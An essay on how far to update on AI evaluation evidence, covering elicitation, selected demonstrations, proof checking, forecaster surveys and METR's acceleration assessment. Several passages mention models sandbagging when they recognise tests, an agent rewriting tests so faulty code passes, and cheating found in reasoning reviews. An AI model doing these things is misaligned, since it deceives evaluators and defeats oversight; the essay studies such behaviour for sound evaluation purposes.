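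Running more trials doesn't help if the test could never have revealed the ability. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the success rate only for the prompts, tools and time that the evaluator used, and a user with better prompts and tools or more time may succeed much more often. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore treats a demonstrated ability as a lower bound on what a model can do.

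A RAND study reported no significant benefit from chatbots in planning a biological attack. According to Walsh, the researchers noticed partway through that some teams were struggling to get past the chatbots' safety features, and added a team with a lot of experience with language models. It scored almost twice as high as the corresponding teams. This was only one team, and its members were also good at reading the academic literature, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from better use of the chatbot. Still, its score shows that the less skilled teams' results were a poor basis for estimating the most that people could achieve.

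How much a null result lowers the probability that a model has an ability depends on how well the evaluator can elicit it. Suppose an evaluator gives a 30% prior to the claim that a model has some dangerous ability, and that a model without it never passes the test. If the evaluator's methods would reveal the ability 90% of the time, a null result lowers the probability to 0.03/0.73, or 4%. If they would reveal it only 20% of the time, the probability falls to 26%. Repeating the same prompts a thousand times hardly helps in the second case, because whatever made them fail once will probably make them fail again.

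For this reason, Kaur argues that evaluators should test their methods on a positive control, a model already known to have the ability. Laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their methods succeed on them. Kaur also warns against counting each prompt in a long, adaptive attack as a separate trial, since an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has made one attempt. A single attempt can still provide strong evidence. If a method succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failure favours the model being acceptable by a factor of 9. It would take about 4,400 fixed prompts, all failing, to reach the same factor if each prompt succeeded 0.1% of the time on dangerous models and 0.05% on acceptable ones.

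A positive control can mislead if the tested model behaves differently from the control. A model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly, and the control would then make the evaluator's methods look more effective than they are. In the example above, suppose the control gives a 90% detection rate, but there is a one-in-three chance that a model with the ability would hide it completely. The real detection rate is then 60%, and the probability that the model has the ability after a null result is 15% instead of 4%.

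## How far to update on a single demonstration

A model that fails at a task sixty times may still be able to do it, and one genuine success proves that it can. A single demonstration can therefore change many minds in a day, but it may show very little about how often the model would succeed, how much help it had, or what else it can do.

### The procedure

The update takes three steps:

1. List the hypotheses that could explain the demonstration, including the dull ones.
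2. Estimate how probable the demonstration was under each hypothesis.
3. Multiply each hypothesis's prior by that probability, then rescale the results so that they add up to 100%.

With only two hypotheses, the third step is the same as multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor.

Suppose a company publishes a video in which its AI agent repairs a serious fault in a large program. The numbers below are invented.

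| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of such a video | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can usually make such repairs | 20% | 60% | 44% |
| It rarely can, and the company chose its best run | 40% | 30% | 44% |
| An engineer helped off camera | 10% | 30% | 11% |
| It can't, and the repair didn't really work | 30% | 1% | 1% |

The video almost rules out the last hypothesis. It is much weaker evidence that the agent usually succeeds, because a company with an unreliable agent could have made the same video. A viewer who considered only the first and last hypotheses would get a Bayes factor of 60 and go from 40% to 98%, even with correct arithmetic.

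The essay *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* argues that the first two steps take most of the effort. To estimate how probable a demonstration was under a hypothesis, a person has to understand the hypothesis well enough to reason about a world where it is true. This is easy when the hypothesis is that a coin is biased, but hard when it is somebody else's theory of how AI will develop. A person also needs at least one explanation more specific than "I don't know", just as a detective needs some idea of how a murder happened before comparing suspects. The essay partly responds to people who complain that others have "failed to update" on recent AI progress. It advises them to name the observation and explain which prediction it makes more plausible and why.

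One risk of this advice is that someone who keeps refining a hypothesis after seeing the evidence can make any result look expected. Writing down the probabilities before the demonstration prevents this, but that is seldom possible when a company announces a result without warning.

### One success and the rate behind it

A single genuine success proves that an AI system can do a task, but leaves its success rate very uncertain. If every success rate is equally likely at the start, one success in one attempt gives a 95% credible interval from 16% to 99%. A second success in a second attempt raises the lower end only to 29%.

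One success can still be good evidence for one particular rate over another. If a company announces a single attempt in advance and it works, the result is 30 times more probable at a success rate of 30% than at 1%. The factor shrinks quickly if the company made many attempts and showed only the best. With a success rate of r and N independent attempts, the chance of having at least one success to show is

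1 − (1 − r)^N

| Attempts | Chance of a success to show at a 30% rate | At a 1% rate | Bayes factor | A 10% prior on the higher rate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% | 30 | 77% |
| 5 | 83% | 5% | 17 | 65% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 18% | 5.5 | 38% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 63% | 1.6 | 15% |
| 500 | nearly 100% | 99% | 1.01 | 10% |

The best of 100 attempts is nearly worthless for telling these rates apart, because even the weaker model would probably have succeeded at least once. If the company also disclosed that the other 99 attempts had failed, the evidence would instead decisively favour the 1% rate, by a factor of about 27 trillion.

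Viewers usually don't know how many attempts there were, and even a moderate suspicion of selection removes most of an impressive demonstration's value as evidence. If a viewer thinks it equally likely that the company made one attempt or 100, the average chance of seeing a success is 65% at the higher rate and 32% at the lower one, so the Bayes factor is only 2. Averaging the Bayes factors for the two cases, instead of the probabilities, would wrongly give about 16.

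### The limit set by mistakes

All of this assumes that the success was genuine. The scoring might be wrong, the answer might have leaked into the training data, or a person might have helped. If the same report would appear 5% of the time when the claim is false, the Bayes factor can't exceed 1/0.05, or 20, even if the report was certain to appear when the claim is true. A Bayes factor of 20 raises a 10% prior to 69% but a 1% prior to only 17%, so for someone who started at 1%, the claim is still probably false.

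Better checking raises the limit, but a more spectacular demonstration doesn't. If two independent checks would each pass a false claim 5% of the time, the limit rises from 20 to 400. But if there is also a 1% chance of a flaw that would fool both, the limit is only about 80. After the first check or two, adding a check that could fail for different reasons is more useful than repeating one already done.

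This limit applies even to mathematical proofs checked by computer. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1 and let a bogus, very short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem pass. The theorem is true, but Lean's acceptance of this proof was no evidence for it.

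### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Two months later, a much more important proof depended on the same kind of checking. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers.

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. Suppose that one in 1,000 is right. If a computer check had a 1% chance of passing a wrong proof, a pass would raise the probability that the proof is right to only 9%. Reaching 99.9% would take a Bayes factor of about a million, or three fully independent checks of that quality.

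The proof had stronger support than that. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), published the day after the release, lists four criteria, each of which rules out a different mistake.

| Possible mistake | What excludes it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement doesn't mean what mathematicians mean | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics |
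| The code doesn't compile | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| The code proves some other statement | Two independent tools matched the theorem to Mathlib's statement |
| A checker accepts an invalid step | Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof |

Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. This addresses the kind of bug Trail of Bits found. The checkers also ran on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered. On 25 November, a group at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six checkers accepted it.

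The proof is correct, so for practical purposes the chance of a mistake no longer limits how far to update. The proof hardly changes the probability that the Riemann hypothesis is true, because mathematicians had already assumed it for decades. But it settles the claim that an expert working with AI could prove the most famous open conjecture in mathematics. Three other questions remain much more open.

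One uncertainty is how much the human mattered. According to Maier, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea and says that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. A success by the two together is about equally probable whether Claude needed an expert's guidance or could have found the proof alone, so the Bayes factor between these hypotheses is close to 1. Only attempts with less guidance, or with a less able guide, could distinguish them.

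The second open question is how many attempts failed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who argues that earlier successes might have come from AI solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, was the problem that people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. This is a good answer to the worry about selection among problems, but it doesn't address selection among attempts. There had been at least two attempts. Anthropic had set Claude to work on the hypothesis in the summer, and OpenAI included it in a larger effort in September. These failures don't affect the existence claim, since a theorem needs only one proof, but they matter for forecasting how likely AI is to solve the next problem of this difficulty.

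OpenAI disclosed much of what it had tried, which companies rarely do. Its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account of running its agents on every Millennium problem still open, along with "a few other high-impact problems". The agents produced about 300 billion tokens (units of text), of which 130 billion went into the successful proof.

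Six of the seven problems were open at the time, so the announcement amounts to one success in six. With a flat prior, that gives a 95% interval from 4% to 58% for the chance of solving a problem of this kind. This wide interval ignores large differences in difficulty between the problems, but it is still more useful than a single success reported alone, which is compatible with almost any rate. The rate also depends on the budget. Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would have cost $15 million at public prices for GPT-6 Astra.

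The third question is whether the ability will spread to other kinds of work. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to carry over to anything that people can test definitively, including improvements to AI itself. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, takes this possibility seriously but also considers that such ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. AI might then solve the hardest mathematical problems but still struggle with tasks such as planning a wedding.

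The proof is only weak evidence for one view over the other, because both allow for superhuman mathematics. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it had a 60% chance of appearing by now if the ability spreads widely and a 40% chance if it doesn't. The Bayes factor is then 1.5, so someone who gave wide spread a 30% probability should move to 39%. Anyone claiming a much larger update has to explain why the proof would have been so unlikely if the ability were narrow.

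### What forecasters had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys 339 experts every month for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). One question is how likely AI is to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute, *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*). The median answer for 2040 was 60%, with a quarter of the experts above 81% and another quarter below 30% (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Bazir's summary of the results for the website Aigazine gives the experts' figure for 2030 as 20%.

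The event came ten months after the panel's report, when Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved one of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) covered the Navier–Stokes proof. This doesn't contradict the experts' 60%, since they had thought the event more likely than not. Their figure for 2030 was less accurate, and the event favors a forecast of 60% for that date over one of 20% by a Bayes factor of 3.

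After the Navier–Stokes proof, the panel's superforecasters still gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve a further Millennium problem by the end of 2026, according to Williams. The Riemann proof followed within weeks. That result is 4 times as likely under a rival's forecast of 40%, so it favours the rival by a factor of 4. Because the superforecasters already knew about the Navier–Stokes proof, this factor doesn't count the earlier surprise again. It is useful evidence but doesn't discredit them, because events with a 10% probability should happen one time in ten.

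What the proof shows about a forecast also depends on how the question is worded. Metaculus (2024) asks when an AI "operating independently" will solve a Millennium problem and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. As of June 2026, the median prediction from 17 forecasters was December 2035. Alpöge produced a Lean archive with Claude and posted it on a website, which meets neither condition, so the result does not contradict this forecast.

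### Single failures

In August 2026, three months before the proof, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, though it found a new related result. According to Scientific American, 60 copies of Claude vetted approaches, 650 ideas didn't work, and people offered little more than encouragement. The mathematician James Maynard saw "no pathway" from any of the approaches to the hypothesis.

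A failure is weak evidence against an ability unless success would have been likely. With the earlier rates of 30% and 1%, one success favours the higher rate by a factor of 30, but one failure favours the lower rate by only 0.99/0.70, or 1.4. About ten failures would cancel one success. In August, even someone who thought Claude might be capable of the proof should have expected most attempts to fail, so this failure justified only a small reduction in the probability that Claude was capable of it.

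Maynard's judgement was stronger evidence than the failure, because it gave a reason why more of the same work wouldn't help. But it covered only the approaches that Claude had tried, and an expert's finding that every known approach is blocked is little evidence about approaches nobody has found yet. The November proof, by Alpöge's account, descends from Stepanov's method, which mathematicians had used to prove a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite fields.

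The failure is also evidence about how much Alpöge contributed. Claude failed with encouragement and succeeded with an expert, as we would expect if the expert was necessary. However, Claude may have improved in between, and a second unguided attempt might have worked. We can't tell which explanation is right from one attempt under each condition.

A single failure is strong evidence when the claim is about reliability. If the two hypotheses are that an agent does a task correctly 99% of the time and 50% of the time, one failure favours the lower figure by a factor of 50. A single verified case also disproves a claim that an agent never does a certain thing.

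Suppose a programmer catches an AI agent rewriting a test so that its faulty code will pass. This shows that the agent can cheat, but not whether it does so constantly or once in a hundred tasks. Measuring the rate takes many runs on a range of tasks, with the honest runs counted too.

How far to update also depends on how the single case was selected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model cheats in 1% of runs and another in 60%. If the programmer ran one task without knowing which model was behind it, seeing it cheat would favour the second model by a factor of 60. Suppose instead that a thousand people each ran one task on the same model, and somebody posted a screenshot of the worst result. Even at a rate of 1%, the chance of at least one case of cheating is over 99.99%, so the screenshot gives almost no information about which model they used. Selection weakens the evidence from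 impressive successes in the same way.

### How 77 forecasters responded to one trial

Researchers seldom record how people actually change their minds in response to one piece of evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute recorded this for 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, whose median forecasts for Active Site's laboratory trial had been too high.

Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or cause a trillion dollars in damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after learning the results. The forecasters also estimated the risk under various hypothetical results from a repeat of the trial with newer models. The last column of the table gives the Bayes factor for an outbreak that each change in the median would imply if it were one person's update.

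| Evidence | Median risk before | Median risk after | Implied Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real result, all 65 who answered twice | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.67 |
| The real result, the 15 who had predicted it best | 0.18% | 0.10% | 0.56 |
| An imagined repeat in which 25% succeed with LLMs and 5% without | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.3 |

A factor of 0.67 means that the result was 1.5 times as probable if no such outbreak happens in 2028 as if one does. The update can be this small even though the trial surprised most of the forecasters, because a very surprising result can be about equally surprising whether or not an outbreak is coming. Such a result should hardly change the forecast of an outbreak.

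The trial could also have lowered the risk estimate by only a limited amount, because the definition of a human-caused outbreak includes accidental releases from laboratories, which have little to do with whether chatbots help novices. If accidents made up half of the 0.3%, even proof that no novice could succeed would leave an estimate of at least 0.15%.

The imagined fivefold uplift would have surprised the forecasters even more. After seeing the real results, they gave a median prediction of only 7% for the LLM group's success rate in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in a 2030 repeat. Yet they said that a success rate of 25% would only about double the risk. Asking forecasters in advance how they would react leaves less room to explain away an unwelcome result later.

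Of the 65 people, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, so the Bayes factor of 0.67 shouldn't be read as a typical forecaster's update. A group's median can move even when the person in the middle doesn't change their forecast. If three forecasters give 0.1%, 0.3% and 2%, and only the third responds to the result, dropping to 0.2%, the median falls from 0.3% to 0.2%, although two of the three made no update and the third moved by a factor of 10.

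The individual forecasts were also very far apart. Before the trial, a quarter of the full sample gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. No plausible reading of a trial with 153 participants could close a gap that large. The forecasts were much closer together in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so some of the change in the median may come from people moving towards the group.

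The nine who raised their forecasts may have been reasonable, because whether a result is good or bad news about a risk depends on what a person expected. Someone who had thought almost no novice could do this work would have learned that about 6% could, with or without LLMs. That figure reassured a virologist who had expected 40%, but it would have worried this person.

### Redwood's revision and double counting

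A Redwood Research essay on large software tasks gives a more detailed record of one person's update. It explains why its author raised the probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, or perhaps 26% if full automation means that dismissing all the human staff would slow progress by only about 5%. These changes imply a Bayes factor of 2.0 to 2.4.

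The essay lists four main reasons: new models had twice beaten expectations, AI agents had completed very large software projects, companies seemed likely to use much more computing power in 2026, and better software around the models seemed likely to improve results on large tasks. The most striking evidence came from the author's own tests. In two software projects that would have taken people 3 to 30 years of work, AI completed what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth after one or two hours of human guidance.

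Updating by a factor of about 2 makes sense once the hypothesis is clear, though it might seem small. The projects were easy to check, so the AI could write tests and keep improving its work until it passed them. Most AI research isn't like that, because it needs expensive experiments or good judgement about which ideas to pursue. On a research task where progress was harder, the AI did between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of work. It also made foolish mistakes when the author tried to automate safety research.

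The same evidence can justify a much larger update on one claim than on another. The demonstrations prompted a much larger revision of the author's estimate of AI's 50% time horizon on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas. The author had expected this horizon to be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite, but raised the estimate to about 20 times, with more than 100 times still plausible.

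The essay doesn't identify the two projects, so readers can't inspect them, and it is hard to judge whether they were typical. But the essay reports disappointing results alongside the impressive ones, and reports that repeated runs with different instructions gave similar results. Both are reasons to worry less about selection.

The four reasons support the same conclusion, but they overlap heavily, so it is easy to count the same evidence more than once. A model that beats expectations on benchmarks will probably also do well on large projects, so the second observation is less surprising after the first. If each reason had a Bayes factor of 2, the four would combine to 16 and raise the 15% to 74% only if they were independent. The essay on understanding hypotheses gives a similar example. Someone whose theory of AI made GPT-4 unlikely should count that against the theory, but shouldn't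 count every later technique for steering such models as further evidence against it. Once one technique had worked, others were likely to work too under most theories.

To avoid double counting, a forecaster can take the evidence one piece at a time and estimate how probable each piece was under each hypothesis, given the pieces already counted. In Redwood's case, the first surprise might justify a factor of 2, and everything after it only another factor of 1.2. Multiplied together, these give 2.4, which raises the probability from 15% to 30%. Redwood is similarly cautious about AI's own contribution to AI research. It had already assumed in its earlier forecast that progress would speed up as AI became more useful, so it had no reason to raise the forecast again when that happened on schedule.

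## Judging the quality of the evidence

Readers of Redwood's essay had to rely on its author's account of what the AI had built. Much of the evidence about AI similarly comes from people with a stake in the answer, who test a proxy for the thing in question and publish part of the results. Readers can find most of the problems with such evidence by asking six questions.

| Question | What a bad answer means |
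|---|---|
| Does the source measure the claim itself or a proxy for it? | The result can be correct and the claim still false |
| Was the test new to the model? | A pass counts for less |
| How hard did the testers try to get the model's best performance? | A failure counts for less |
| Who ran the test, and who gains from the result? | A result that suits the tester counts for less |
| What did the source withhold? | Readers depend on the source's judgement |
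| Does it rest on evidence already counted? | It may add nothing |

### Leaked answers and weak prompts

Contamination mainly makes a pass less informative, while weak elicitation mainly makes a failure less informative. Suppose models with a certain ability pass a test 90% of the time, and models without it pass 5% of the time. In one scenario, there is a 30% chance that the answers leaked into the training data, which would let any model pass. In another, there is a 50% chance that the prompts are so poor that a model with the ability does no better than one without it.

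| Test | Bayes factor for the ability after a pass | Bayes factor against it after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 18 | 9.5 |
| 30% chance of leaked answers | 2.8 | 9.5 |
| 50% chance of useless prompts | 9.5 | 1.8 |

The possible leak makes a pass much weaker evidence but doesn't weaken a failure, since a model that failed can't have had the answers. Poor prompts mainly weaken failures as evidence. Someone who discounts all results equally because "benchmarks are unreliable" will therefore trust some too much and others too little.

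If a share c of the questions leaked into the training data and the model got all of those right, an observed score s implies a score of (s − c)/(1 − c) on the rest. An observed score of 80% implies 75% on the rest if a fifth of the questions leaked, and 60% if half did. Outsiders rarely see the training data, so c is hard to find, but they can write new questions of similar difficulty and see how far the score falls.

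They can also ask the developer. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers raised its confidence that the measured capabilities weren't misleading. METR also had an AI review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose and revealed many cases of cheating. The value of the checklist answers depends on OpenAI's honesty, but specific written answers make it easier to hold the company to account.

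### Biology on a computer and in a laboratory

The gap between a proxy and an outcome can be very large. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) compared novices who had LLMs with novices who had only the internet. The participants worked on eight sets of biology problems and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet.

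In Active Site's laboratory trial, by contrast, the success rate with LLMs was 0.79 times the rate without them, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The two studies' intervals do not quite overlap. If the logarithms of both ratios have roughly normal errors, the difference is about 2.5 standard errors (p ≈ 0.01), so chance alone is a poor explanation for it. The studies also differed in many ways, including what they measured. The laboratory trial measured whether participants completed a chain of experiments, which involved keeping cells alive, while the other study measured accuracy on questions answered on a computer.

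The computer-based result is evidence about laboratory work, but much weaker evidence than the interval suggests. Suppose someone gives a 50% probability to the claim that LLMs at least double novices' success in the laboratory. A large gain on computer tasks might have a 90% chance if the claim is true and a 60% chance if it is false, because knowing what to do is only part of laboratory work. The Bayes factor is then 1.5, so the probability rises to 60%. Recruiting ten times as many participants would narrow the interval around 4.16 but hardly change the Bayes factor.

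The laboratory result may also understate what the models can do. Righetti points out in a post for METR that such a trial measures the model's ability together with the participants' skill in using it. Outside developers may need months to build the tools that make a new model more useful, and a trial that starts early will miss them.

Zhang and colleagues' data support the point about skill, since models working alone often did better than the novices using them. In Active Site's trial, however, heavier use of models brought no clear benefit. Despite these reservations, Righetti writes that the trial still suggests a lower risk than most experts had inferred from benchmarks alone.

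### Trials that go out of date

Developers launched four new frontier models while Active Site's trial was running. Righetti reports that the trial took four people over a year of dedicated work, whereas a company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker benchmark tests that companies run on every model. People could then still use an old trial to estimate how far benchmark gains carry over to real work. Righetti limits the proposal to releases that a company can still reverse or restrict, because a late warning doesn't help if anyone can download the model's weights.

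METR's 2025 trial, in which AI slowed developers down, also went out of date quickly. For each of 246 tasks, METR randomly decided whether the 16 developers could use AI. By February 2026, METR had concluded from new data that more recent models speed developers up materially. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the trial's design had also stopped working.

One cause was selection. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI. Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI would save 60% of the time on half of them and 10% on the other half. The average saving is 35%. If the developer withholds 30 of the tasks that AI helps with most, the average saving on the other 70 is about 24%. A randomized study of those 70 tasks could estimate that figure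 correctly, but it would understate the average saving across all 100.

Developers had also started running several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on one task a misleading measure. If a developer runs three tasks at once and each takes 90 minutes instead of 60, the trial records a 50% slowdown, even though the developer now finishes two tasks an hour instead of one.

Both problems made AI look less helpful than it was, so METR could still conclude that the true speedup was probably larger than its raw data showed. The direction of an error is often much easier to work out than its size, and sometimes knowing the direction is enough to make a decision.

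### Who gains from the number

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were merging eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware noted that the figures were self-reported and unaudited, and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

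Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what an eightfold rise in lines of code implies for research. Assuming that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, every economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree, and Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. The assumption about lines is the weak point, because if AI uses twice as many lines for the same job, the eightfold rise is really fourfold, and some of the extra code may not have been worth writing.

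Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* works out what another of Anthropic's figures would mean. On one reading, Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but technical staff who do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The essay calls this very unlikely. Restating a number as a choice is an easy way to find out whether anyone believes it.

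A company with an incentive to publish a figure is likely to do so whether or not the figure is sound. If it would publish a flattering number 90% of the time when the number was sound and 60% of the time when it was misleading, publication has a Bayes factor of only 1.5 in favor of the number being sound. If it would make an embarrassing admission 50% of the time when the admission was true and 5% of the time when it was false, the factor is 10. Anthropic's warning that its own number is too high therefore deserves more trust than the number.

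The incentive can also reverse. A company may want its AI to look transformative when it sells shares, but it has a reason to prefer a low estimate of acceleration in a safety report, because a high one could cross a danger threshold that the company set.

Independent evaluators have interests too. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists those that METR disclosed in its assessment of Anthropic. METR took no payment but did accept free use of Claude. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. This is probably the most serious of the three because it applies to every evaluator that depends on a company's cooperation.

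### One result in several places

METR's assessment came out on 5 November 2026. By the next day, Bot Mutiny and EconoTimes had reported the 1.9-fold acceleration, and other articles followed. A reader who saw three of them might think the evidence was getting stronger. The earlier example had a sceptic with a 10% prior and a report with a Bayes factor of 6. The table shows what happens if the sceptic counts every article as a new result.

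| Articles counted as independent | Combined Bayes factor | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 40% |
| 2 | 36 | 80% |
| 3 | 216 | 96% |
| 4 | 1,296 | 99% |

Only the 40% figure is correct, however accurate the articles are. A second article can only reduce the small chance that the first one misquoted METR.

The overlap between two analyses of mostly the same data is harder to see. Mowshowitz writes that the document released with an Anthropic Haiku model had put the acceleration at about 1.7, and that adding recent unreleased models raised it to 1.9. Both figures come from one series of scores. Suppose the second analysis would agree with the first 95% of the time if progress had doubled and, because the same flaw would mislead both, 80% of the time if it hadn't. The second analysis then has a Bayes factor of 1.19 and should move the sceptic from 40% to 44%, well short of 80%.

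Two numbers can also agree because one of them could have taken almost any value. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asks how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress. Computing power is a separate input to progress, so software progress must have sped up by more than a factor of two, perhaps two to three. Better software itself depends on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra then rounds up to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

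Cotra says this estimate of the labour speedup lines up "surprisingly well" with the 12-fold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, but also calls it very uncertain. The estimate squares the software speedup, which assumes that labour and experiments matter equally. With a software speedup of 2.5, giving labour 70% of the weight produces a labour speedup of 3.7, and giving it 30% produces 21. The agreement between the calculation and the polls is therefore weak evidence for either, because the calculation depends so heavily on the assumed weights and staff voted in the polls with emoji reactions.

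### What METR saw and could not publish

Anthropic gave METR internal training data, time with its researchers and benchmark scores for unreleased models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor got a chance to use the unreleased models. Most of the METR team concluded that progress on well-specified tasks had about doubled.

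The public can examine only part of the case for that conclusion. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score, not for the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Other assumptions about difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fitted the data about equally well.

Even if the pace did double, AI may not be the reason. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a thread still running when METR published, points out that OpenAI's models had a similar break in their trend in 2024. Their rate of improvement roughly doubled when reasoning models arrived, and nobody credited AI assistance, because agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, perhaps because the company got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later.

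dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found another candidate. A one-time jump with the arrival of Mythos, a larger class of Anthropic model, fits quite well if the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the old one. METR had argued only against a jump with no change of slope.

A doubled slope is about equally likely under nostalgebraist's explanation and METR's, so it can't help us choose between them. Further data might, because the line should keep bending upwards if AI is doing a growing share of the research, but should stay straight at the new slope if the cause was a single improvement in training. The two positions are also closer than they first appear. METR thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and credits AI with most of the acceleration only by October 2026.

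METR's evidence on that last point is largely redacted. METR says Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, and it would apply equally to evidence that AI's role was small, so the redactions are no clue to what was removed.

The public has to rely on METR's testimony. Suppose a reader gives a 50% probability to the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration, and thinks that METR, having seen everything, would endorse the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it weren't. METR's endorsement then has a Bayes factor of 2.7 and raises the probability to 73%. Someone who could read the redacted pages might reasonably end up at 95%, or at 30%.

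Readers can judge the evidence much better because METR could say when a redaction mattered. Its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on four companies, stated that it had noted every redaction important to its conclusions. Readers can therefore tell that the November assessment has a much larger gap. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR hadn't reached a conclusion by then, so the cancellation is no evidence of a bad result, but the question remains unanswered.

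A veto over publication is worse than a redaction, because it can remove a whole review without leaving a visible gap. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic had such a veto, that it redacted nothing, and that their conclusions did not change during its checks. This is reassuring about their review, but readers still can't tell whether other reviews were vetoed.

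Suppose a reviewer writes a favourable review 80% of the time when a risk is low and 30% of the time when it is high. A favourable review then has a Bayes factor of 2.7. If the company quietly vetoes half of all unfavourable reviews, 89% of the published reviews will be favourable when the risk is low and 46% when it is high, so the factor for a published favourable review falls to 1.9. If the company vetoed every unfavourable review, the factor would be 1.

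### Just under a factor of two

In August 2026, before METR's assessment, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, though not yet twice as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) covered the statement at the time. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Brinsa reports that METR used the private numbers to calculate a speedup of 1.97 for one leading indicator. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

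Suppose the estimate has a standard error of about 20%, close to what METR's own interval implies. Each estimate below would then justify saying that progress had not yet doubled.

| Central estimate | Probability that the true figure is above 2 |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.5% |
| 1.6 | 13% |
| 1.97 | 47% |

A reader of the public statement can't tell whether the chance of having crossed the line is one in 200 or nearly one in two. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was on the high side would lower the 47%, perhaps to 30% if the best guess was really 1.8, but that is still too high to conclude with confidence that the line wasn't crossed. Publishing the estimate with its interval would have fixed this without revealing anything confidential beyond the number itself.

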